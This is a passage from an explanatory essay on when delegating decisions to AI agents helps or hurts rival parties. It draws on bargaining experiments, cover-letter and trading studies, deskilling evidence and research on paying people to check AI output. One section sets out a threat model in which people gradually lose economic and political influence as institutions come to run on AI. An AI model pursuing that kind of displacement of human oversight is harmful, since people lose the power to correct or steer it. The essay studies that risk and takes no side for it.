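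| 2 | −1 | +3 | Prisoner's dilemma, too little delegation |
| 6 | −5 | −1 | Harmony game, nobody delegates |

The phrase fits the middle row. In the bottom row, people who hold back are right to do so, and a rule that made everyone delegate would raise their earnings but leave them less satisfied. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how much the players valued control, so we can't tell from their data which of these rows applies.

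Players may also have refused because they didn't know how good the Delegate was. The instructions deliberately left out that the AI outperformed people in simulations, and participants who trusted AI more beforehand used it more. If players refused only because they underrated the Delegate, they were playing a harmony game badly, and showing them the Delegate's record would be enough to change their choice. Zhu and colleagues recommend doing this, and suggest a Delegate that acts on its own unless the user vetoes the move within a short time. A veto would make giving up control less of a drawback, so it would also help in the middle row.

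The measured gain may also leave out the value of trust. People tend to propose even swaps, such as one chip for one chip, which waste some of the possible profit. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people likewise made concessions out of fairness, while language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers. Zhu and colleagues argue that such concessions build trust over time. Losing that trust harms nobody in a game that ends after nine turns, but it might harm two insurers that settle claims with each other for decades.

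### The price of being taken for an AI

Players in the chip game couldn't tell who was using AI. Delegators may do worse when others can tell. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over how to split 12 points. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. The screen labelled each opponent as Human or AI, but people made every decision.

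In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned 72.5 pence a round, 18 per cent less than the 87.9 pence earned by those labelled Human. Other players offered "AI" players less from the start and left them out of deals slightly more often. It made little difference whether the instructions described the AI as acting independently or on behalf of a person.

Most of this penalty is a transfer, since the points one player loses go to the others. Players earned 76.8 pence each in groups where everyone had the AI label, not much less than the 80.5 pence in groups where everyone had the Human label. The penalty also seemed to shrink when more opponents had the AI label, from 14.7 pence against two Human opponents to 10 pence against two AI opponents, but the estimates are uncertain enough that they may not really differ.

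By itself, the label gives everyone a reason not to delegate, and nobody is worse off for it. But suppose that an AI agent also saved its user time worth 12 pence a round. Someone who delegated alone would lose 2.7 pence. If two players delegated, the third would gain 2 pence by delegating too, and each of the three would then be 8.3 pence better off than if nobody had delegated. This is a stag hunt, in which everyone would benefit from delegating together but nobody wants to go first. In such a market, slow adoption wouldn't show that AI agents are useless or harmful.

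Godazgar and colleagues studied only the effect of the AI label. Their participants didn't choose whether to delegate, and people played the part of the AI agents. A real agent might bargain better or worse than they did.

### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents bargained over real belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to sell and buy. Each got $100 to spend. Their agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting them. In the market whose deals counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One employee's agent mistakenly bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, and he bore the cost.

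Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service. This suggests that g was positive for many of them, since people sold things, such as a broken bicycle, that they would otherwise never have got round to selling. But no employees traded without AI for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much better off delegating made the participants. The market was also a friendly one, made up of volunteers from one company.

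The experiment does give evidence about a second choice, how good an agent to use. Anthropic ran three more markets in parallel. In two of the four, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Participants hardly noticed the difference. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results.

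These price differences are transfers between buyers and sellers, so upgrading can easily become a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the better agent costs an extra $1 per deal and the two price effects add up. A seller who upgrades alone gains $1.68, and a buyer who upgrades alone gains $1.45. If both upgrade, the price effects nearly cancel, leaving the seller $0.77 and the buyer $1.23 worse off than if both had kept the weaker agent.

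Better agents may also find trades that weaker ones miss. Opus users made about two more deals each than Haiku users. That difference could make it worthwhile for everyone to upgrade, but only if the Opus agents found additional trades rather than reaching the same bargains before the Haiku agents did.

*AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Deng, 2026) registered a field experiment whose results are still to come. Participants bargain with real sellers, who are strangers to them, on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace, and receive different kinds of help from AI. Such an experiment would have to track outcomes for sellers as well as buyers to distinguish a better price for the buyer from a better deal for both.

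AI can also improve deals without representing either side. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, had 344 people negotiate the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, an AI go-between then interviewed the buyer and seller separately and in confidence, and proposed a revised deal. The revision replaced the original only if both accepted, which happened 87 per cent of the time. People evidently miss a lot of mutual gain that an AI can find when it knows both sides' interests. But either party could reject the revision, so neither had to take a deal it considered worse. Ash and Birch don't have that protection when each deploys its own agent, so the high acceptance rate isn't evidence that competing delegates would do as well.

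### Delegates that can't back out

Older experiments gave people delegates in a game that was already a social dilemma. In the standard version of this "collective-risk" game, six players start with 40 units each and can pay into a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund reaches 120 units, they keep whatever they have left. Otherwise, they have a 90 per cent chance of losing everything.

Each player's fair share is 20. If the other five pay theirs, a player who also pays keeps 20, while one who pays nothing has a 10 per cent chance of keeping 40, which is worth 4 on average. If the others pay nothing, one player can't reach the target alone, so paying is a waste. The game is therefore a stag hunt when players choose between paying their fair share and paying nothing, and groups fail when their members don't trust one another to pay.

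*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) compared groups of people who played for themselves with groups whose members had to hand the whole game to an artificial agent. These agents followed simple rules and were far less capable than language models. Groups that delegated contributed more and reached the target more often, probably because people who choose an agent before the game can't change their minds midway when somebody else has contributed too little. Yet participants expected agents to contribute less than people, which would make them reluctant to trust a rival that delegates. The benefit was also weaker in groups that mixed people and agents.

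Committing to a delegate can hurt a group when the delegate is wrong. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), people programmed agents, played a game, and then reprogrammed them for a second game with the same group. Those who delegated contributed more in the second game but weren't more successful. Some groups narrowly missed the target because of small errors in their agents' rules that nobody could correct during play. By contrast, *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) had found in a mathematical model that a slightly wrong delegate still does better than a person who makes mistakes during play.

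These experiments compare groups in which everyone delegated with groups in which nobody did, which most of the other studies can't do. They don't show whether a player would choose to delegate alone, because the experimenters decided who delegated. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026), a review of the wider field, still lists two questions as open: whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest, and how it affects long-run inequality.

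### When every cover letter is good

Job applicants are rivals too, and many now let AI write their applications. A good cover letter used to be informative because it was hard to write. Suppose a letter tailored to the job raises an applicant's expected earnings by $10, and writing it takes $5 worth of a skilled programmer's time but $15 worth of a weak one's. Only the skilled programmer writes it, so an employer can use the letter to tell them apart. Once AI makes such letters almost free, both applicants send one and the employer ignores them. The skilled programmer has saved $5 but lost an advantage worth $10. Writing by hand again would cost $5 and gain nothing, because the employer couldn't tell the difference.

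Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found this pattern on Freelancer.com, where programmers apply for small jobs with a bid and a short letter. Before language models, a letter that was one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved an applicant's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailored letters fell sharply, and the letters no longer predicted whether the hired programmer would complete the job.

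To estimate who gained and lost, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before language models and simulated what would happen if letters carried no information at all:

| | Change when letters carry no information |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of programmers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wage | −5% |
| Programmers' total gain from the market | −4% |
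| Employers' total gain | Up by less than 1% |
| Both together | −1% |

Programmers as a group lose even though they no longer spend time on letters. Each has a reason to use AI whatever the others do, so the market fits a social dilemma for the average programmer, but not for everyone. The least able get more work and probably prefer the new market, so a ban on AI letters wouldn't have the support of every applicant, which Oye's strict standard requires. Employers gain slightly, because lower wages more than make up for weaker hires. Their gain offsets only part of the programmers' loss, so the loss isn't simply a transfer to employers.

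The simulation models only one effect of AI and leaves out any help AI gives programmers with the job itself. That help could turn the 4 per cent loss into a gain.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies Freelancer.com's launch of an AI cover letter writer in April 2023. Only members with certain paid plans could use the tool, and employers couldn't see who had used it. The data cover eight months and more than five million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs.

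Access to the tool raised an applicant's chance of hearing back from an employer by 5.2 per cent, though that estimate isn't robust. The link between a tailored letter and a reply weakened by 52 per cent. It also weakened for letters written without the tool, so applicants who wrote their own lost part of their advantage. This loss is the spillover x, which a comparison of users with non-users would miss.

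But Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or wages, whereas Galdin and Silbert's simulation showed losses. The two results are compatible because the tool wrote only about a sixth of the letters after its launch, while the simulation removes all the information from every letter. Employers also adapted by relying more on applicants' work histories, and the link between those histories and replies rose by 22 per cent. That may protect employers and established freelancers while making it harder for newcomers to get a first job.

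Applicants could also choose how much to delegate, and most sent the AI's letter with little or no editing. When the same person spent one standard deviation longer on editing, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a difference equal to about two thirds of the average chance for a letter written with the tool. Part of this difference may arise because people took more trouble over jobs that suited them. But if editing itself helps, effort still improves an applicant's chances, and the letter keeps some value as a signal.

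### Races measured in microseconds

Financial trading has the longest record of rivals delegating to machines, though mostly to much simpler software than today's AI. An exchange fills orders in the order they arrive. When news changes a share's value, any offer still standing at the old price is a bargain for whoever takes it first. Firms therefore race to take such offers, while the firms that posted them race to cancel.

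*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) measured races to trade using London Stock Exchange records from 43 days in 2015. Ordinary market data show only who won, but these records also included the failed attempts. Shares in a typical large company had about one race a minute, and the most common margin of victory was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races accounted for about a fifth of all trading. Each was worth only a couple of pounds, but the paper estimated that races were worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

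Ordinary investors pay for this, because firms that expect to lose some races quote slightly worse prices to everyone. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that this costs £42 per £1 million traded, or 0.0042 per cent, and that the cost of trading would be 17 per cent lower without the races.

For the firms, speed is close to a pure prisoner's dilemma. Each gains by being faster than its rivals, but when all of them buy faster equipment, the number of bargains stays the same. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) found that one kind of price gap between Chicago and New York lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, while the profit from each gap barely changed. The money that investors lose is at first a transfer to the winning firms, but whatever they spend of it on cables and microwave towers that only save a few millionths of a second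 is wasted.

This doesn't mean investors would be better off with human traders. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) studied the New York Stock Exchange's automation of its price quotes in 2003. The exchange introduced the change for different shares at different times, so the study could compare shares that had it with shares that didn't yet. More automated trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices for large companies' shares, which made them cheaper to trade.

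The two findings concern different changes. Replacing people with software helped investors, but replacing fast software with slightly faster software mostly didn't. Budish and colleagues proposed keeping the software but having the exchange collect orders for a fraction of a second and fill them all at one price. Arriving a millionth of a second earlier would then give a trader no advantage.

### Where all sides gained

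The strongest evidence of shared gains comes from the collective-risk groups and from investors after share quotes were automated. In both cases, researchers could compare outcomes with and without widespread delegation. The clearest dilemmas arose where the payoff depended on beating or standing out from rivals, as with trading speed and cover letters.

| Case | Comparison with little or no delegation | Closest description |
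|---|---|---|
| Chip trading with a Delegate | Groups from an earlier experiment | Probably gains for all; a dilemma of too little delegation if using it costs the user more than it brings |
| Players labelled AI | Yes, but only for the label | Harmony game with no delegation, unless AI brings other benefits |
| Project Deal | None | Unknown for using agents at all; possibly a dilemma over upgrading them |
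| Collective-risk game | Groups of people playing for themselves | All gain together; a player's own incentive to delegate is unknown |
| AI-written applications | Simulation, and data from before the tool | Dilemma for the average applicant, but the weakest gain |
| Automated trading | Shares not yet automated | Investors gain |
| Faster trading software | Estimate of a market without races | Dilemma among trading firms, and a cost to investors |

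None of these cases involves large firms handing central decisions to current AI systems. The missing comparison, with firms that don't delegate, is hardest to make in that situation. For example, once every insurer has automated its claims, no insurer without AI is left to compare them with. The New York exchange's staggered introduction was useful because it preserved such a comparison for a few months.

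## Can delegation that starts out good for everyone become a dilemma?

So far g and x have been fixed, but both can change as delegation spreads. Suppose Ash and Birch start with g = 7 and x = 6, so each gains 1 when both delegate. Both then stop training claims handlers. Each used to hire people the other had trained, so as this shared pool shrinks, the amount each insurer's delegation costs the other rises from 6 to 10. Each now loses 3 when both delegate, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma even though neither has changed its decision to delegate. The change can also go the other way, for instance if the software makes fewer mistakes that hurt the rival.

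### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues, whose paper Davidson was answering, describe how delegation could become bad for a whole society. They start from the idea that economies and states serve people largely because they depend on them. US consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour. Most people have money because firms need their work, and that money gives firms a reason to make what people want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives even a dictator's subjects some leverage.

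In their account, people lose this influence in roughly five steps:

1. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at one task after another. Firms that keep people in charge fall behind rivals that don't. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of computing power, while a person takes years to train and comes with payroll taxes and labour rules.
2. Firms and workers expect more automation, so they invest less in human skills, even for tasks that AI can't do yet. That makes people less competitive and speeds up their replacement.
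3. Most income stops going to workers. Ordinary people have less to spend, and firms have less reason to make what they want.
4. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI profits and use AI for policing, defence and administration. They lose less by ignoring their citizens, and no human officers are left to refuse an order.
5. Companies that profit from AI use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more AI.

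Taxing AI and paying people an income is the obvious remedy for the third step, but as Kulveit told Davidson, it makes people more dependent on a state that relies less on them by the fourth step.

The early steps of delegation could look like a harmony game, with cheaper goods, less crime and better public services. People might even be richer than ever while they lose their say over what happens. They might only later struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities. At every stage, each firm contributes only a tiny part of the loss, so it still gains from delegating.

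Kulveit and colleagues published this argument as a position paper at a machine-learning conference, without a formal model or data on the whole process. The first step has many precedents. The fourth rests largely on an analogy with countries that live on oil money instead of taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions can survive oil wealth. However, Norway still needs its people's work, and no country has yet tried to do without its people's work.

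### When few people check

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes a smaller dilemma among people who use AI in their work. Each can check the AI's output or accept it with little scrutiny. Skipping the check saves a person time, but when most people skip it, errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them. Those who still check look slow by comparison, so they stop checking too, a result Hila calls lock-in.

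Hila derives little of this. The model assumes the payoff order T > R > P > S, with checking as cooperation, so the situation is a prisoner's dilemma by definition. All that follows from the payoffs is that self-interested users stop checking. Hila also assumes that skills fade and that quality falls as more people delegate, and has no data on how fast. The payoff to someone who delegates is

U(n) = P(n)/C + rn

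where n is the number of people who delegate, P(n) is the quality of their output, C is the effort it takes, and r is the benefit of working the same way as others.

Whether this produces a dilemma depends on how fast P(n) falls. In an example with invented numbers, n is the share of people who delegate, P/C starts at 12, and r is 3. People who check get 8, plus up to 3 depending on how many others check. If everyone checks, each gets 11, and the first person to stop checking gets 12.

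| Fall in P/C if everyone delegates | Each gets if everyone delegates | A lone checker gets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 8 | Everyone delegates and gains |
| 6 | 9 | 8 | Everyone delegates and loses |
| 8 | 7 | 8 | Half delegate, and everyone gets 9.5 |

Hila's lock-in is the case where quality falls by 6. If quality falls by 8, careful work becomes scarce enough to be worth doing again, though everyone is still worse off than at the start. Hila allows for a similar outcome, in which a lasting minority of careful users prevents full lock-in. Organisations could also require audits and disclosure of AI use. Hila expects disclosure in small teams to be a coordination problem that people can solve by talking.

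Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, explain more fully why the damage would fall on others. In their model, a person who works through a problem learns about their own case and adds a little to the community's knowledge, and good decisions need both kinds of knowledge. An AI agent that gives good personal advice makes that effort less worthwhile, and people who cut back on it ignore the small loss to everyone else. If the AI's accuracy passes a threshold and people cut back readily enough, shared knowledge eventually disappears. The model also has a best level of accuracy, beyond which more accurate AI makes people worse off.

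Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model has identical generations that never overlap, so it leaves out older people who pass on what they know. Such people could slow a collapse considerably. But experienced claims handlers can't pass anything on if Ash and Birch have stopped hiring beginners.

*Cognitive Debt* (2026) combines both kinds of pressure. Its model includes people who consider the value of their own skills but not what those skills add to society's ability to check AI. They also keep their AI use high to avoid falling behind a common benchmark, although they would all prefer a world with less AI use.

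### Paying people to watch a machine that is usually right

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found in 2025 that paying people to check an AI's work gets more expensive for employers as the AI improves, as the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When better AI makes oversight harder* explains. Someone who checks a very reliable system almost never finds an error, so pay that depends on results gives them little reason to look.

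Suppose Ash pays its claims handlers a bonus, on top of their ordinary pay, for every claim they settle correctly. Checking a claim takes $2 worth of effort and always catches a mistake. If the AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time, checking raises a handler's chance of the bonus by 10 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $20. If the AI is wrong 1 per cent of the time, it must be $200. Let each mistake that nobody catches cost Ash $5,000:

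| AI error rate | Bonus needed per correct claim | Expected loss per claim without checks | What Ash does | Cost to Ash per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 | $500 | Pays for checks | $20 |
| 2% | $100 | $100 | Either | $100 |
| 1% | $200 | $50 | Drops the checks | $50 |
| 0.1% | $2,000 | $5 | Drops the checks | $5 |

Better AI makes Ash worse off at first. At an error rate of 1 per cent, Ash drops the checks even though $2 of effort would prevent an expected loss of $50. Ash does better than it would with the worst system in the table only when the error rate is below 0.4 per cent. Bastani and Cachon therefore expect some firms to delay adopting better AI, or to prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

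Ash also stops checking sooner if others bear most of the losses. If it pays a tenth of each loss and policyholders bear the rest, it drops the checks once the error rate falls below about 6 per cent.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the pay needed to keep people checking grows without limit as errors become rarer. Their proof assumes that pay can't be negative. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a $200 fine for each missed mistake would be enough to keep a handler checking and would cost Ash far less than the bonus, but many countries restrict such fines.

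Yin and colleagues also suggest planting mistakes as a remedy. If Ash plants a mistake in 5 per cent of claims and pays $40 for each one caught, a handler earns an average of $2 per claim checked, however good the AI is. This works only if handlers can't tell planted mistakes from real ones.

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters fits the theory. Collins reports in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with a better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its advice blindly and didn't improve with practice. Recruiters whose AI was right only 75 per cent of the time stayed more alert and became more skilled.

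### Evidence of lost skills

Direct evidence that AI erodes existing skills is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that measured such a loss among clinicians. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of those they did without it in the three months after. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in patients may explain part of the difference.

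A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and recorded how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
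| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unassisted work. But the Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is also compatible with a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. The less experienced doctors had gained well over a year of extra practice by the last phase, which could hide a loss.

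People may also fail to acquire skills in the first place. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which software developers learned a new programming library. Those with AI were not significantly more productive and scored 17 per cent lower on a later test. Developers who asked the AI conceptual questions kept learning, while those who handed over the work didn't. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a similar effect on reading comprehension. In one analysis, people who had used AI later solved 78 per cent of problems without help, compared with 89 per cent for those who hadn't, and skipped 6 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

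These studies don't show a social dilemma by themselves. If Ash's staff lose skills that only Ash needs, the loss reduces Ash's own g. Ash may overlook this, as the short-sighted workers in Aouad and colleagues' model do, but that is ignorance rather than conflict, and better information could correct it. The loss becomes a spillover when rivals draw on the same trained people or knowledge.

### Which starting point to compare with

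Lost skills also affect how well people can do without AI. Take the original dilemma, with g = 7 and x = 10. Both insurers delegate and get −3, when they could have had 0. Some years later their experienced handlers have gone. An insurer that returned to human decisions would now make expensive mistakes, which lowers its payoff by 4:

| What the insurers do | Payoff with skills intact | Payoff after skills are lost |
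|---|---|---|
| Neither delegates | 0 | −4 |
| Only this insurer delegates | 7 | 7 |
| Only its rival delegates | −10 | −14 |
| Both delegate | −3 | −3 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |

An insurer's own gain from delegating has risen from 7 to 11 because the alternative has got worse, not because delegation has improved. That gain is now more than the spillover of 10, so both insurers prefer mutual delegation to going back. By the looser definition they are in a harmony game, although each is 3 worse off than at the start.

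Suppose economists now choose some markets at random, have every insurer there stop using AI for a year, and compare them with the other markets. Insurers without AI get −4 and the others get −3, so the economists report that AI makes everyone better off by 1. They are right about what would happen if insurers stopped now, but their result doesn't show that insurers were right to start, and it would mislead a country whose insurers still have their skills.

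The colonoscopy figures show how this could happen. If the Polish doctors had found adenomas in 25 per cent of their AI-assisted procedures, a study comparing those with the unassisted procedures of the same months would have found a benefit from AI, even though both detection rates were below the 28.4 per cent recorded before AI was introduced. Aouad and colleagues cite Bondi and Johnson, who argue on similar grounds that standard estimates overstate AI's net effect on productivity.

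The right baseline for judging delegation is the payoff from restraint today if nobody had delegated. Results from before AI may not match it. If fraud had become harder to detect in the meantime, the payoff from restraint might have fallen to −4 even with skilled staff, and delegation would then be a real improvement. Researchers can estimate the baseline from comparable markets that never delegated, as long as some remain.

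### When AI becomes more reliable

Delegation can also start as a dilemma and become good for everyone. Suppose it saves an insurer 8 before any failures. Today's software makes mistakes that cost its owner 5 and the rival 10, and the rival also loses 2 in business. Changing only how often the software fails gives:

| Failures compared with today | Own gain | Cost to rival | Result for each if both delegate | What both do |
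|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many | −2 | 22 | −24 | Restrain and get 0 |
| The same | 3 | 12 | −9 | Delegate and lose |
| Half as many | 5.5 | 7 | −1.5 | Delegate and lose |
| A fifth as many | 7 | 4 | +3 | Delegate and gain |

The dilemma ends once failures fall by more than 60 per cent. But if the rival lost 9 in business instead of 2, each insurer would end up at −1 even with perfect software, because reliable software doesn't stop firms from taking each other's customers.

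Evidence about reliability supports this hope for some tasks more than for delegation in general. In the studies that Aouad and colleagues review, AI raised productivity in writing, coding and customer support when the work was within its abilities. On a harder task, consultants with AI were less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. Some of these studies tested models that are now old, so they show that reliability matters but not how reliable current agents are. In Demir's more recent test on court rulings, errors were common, but a cheap second model caught many of them.

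In Aouad and colleagues' model, a more capable AI tool can also reduce output if it fails as often as before. Suppose a task needs 10 units of work, each worth $10 to the worker and costing $4 in effort. An AI tool does 5 units but fails completely one time in five, and the worker has to choose how much to do before finding out whether it failed. The worker does the other 5. A sixth would matter only when the AI failed, so it would be worth $2 on average and cost $4. Average output is 9 units. A better tool does all 10 units but still fails one time in five. The worker now does nothing, for the same reason, and average output falls to 8. If the better tool failed only one time in fifty, average output would be 9.8. The problem disappears if the worker can see that the AI has failed and step in.

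The total damage from failures also depends on how severe each one is. If agents fail half as often but firms trust them with decisions that do three times as much damage when they go wrong, the expected damage rises by half. The break-in at Hugging Face was one of these rare but damaging failures, which average error rates barely reflect.

### Is there time to respond?

Slow change gives people a chance to notice that things are getting worse and turn back. Davidson expects truthful AI advisers to warn leaders in time. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that noticing would be enough, because the companies that gain from AI would use their growing wealth to shape the political response.

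Some losses would also be hard to see. In the early stages that Kulveit and colleagues describe, GDP grows and technology advances, so the usual statistics look good. They propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and the complexity of laws, but they admit that many of these systems have no outside reference point. Skill loss is easier to detect if some work continues without AI. Budzyń and colleagues could measure it because the Polish doctors still did unassisted procedures and the centres had earlier results for comparison. Ash could likewise keep sending a random tenth of its claims to people, which would measure the loss and slow it.

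Whether people can turn back depends on what they have lost. Going by the Norwegian trial, doctors may recover their skills fairly quickly, but firms that have dismissed their staff need longer. Suppose Ash and Birch both go back, get −4 a year for three years while they retrain people, and then return to 0. Compared with continuing to delegate, each loses 1 a year during retraining and gains 3 a year afterwards, so they break even after four years. If retraining takes 15 years, they break even after 20. They would also need an agreement, because each could gain 11 a year by delegating while the other retrained.

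Shared knowledge poses the same problem on a larger scale. The MIT Stone Center's summary of Acemoglu and colleagues' paper describes a temporary moratorium on agentic AI until public knowledge has recovered, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. Countries would have to give up useful AI advice during the moratorium, and any country that broke it would have that advice to itself.

Political influence would be the hardest to recover, because people would need influence to get it back. Kulveit and colleagues think intervention is still possible, but they see most limits on AI as stopgaps, since countries that hold back may lose power to those that don't. If they are right, slow change helps only if people act before they have clear proof of harm. But the evidence that people will lose political influence this way is much weaker than the evidence that they can lose skills.
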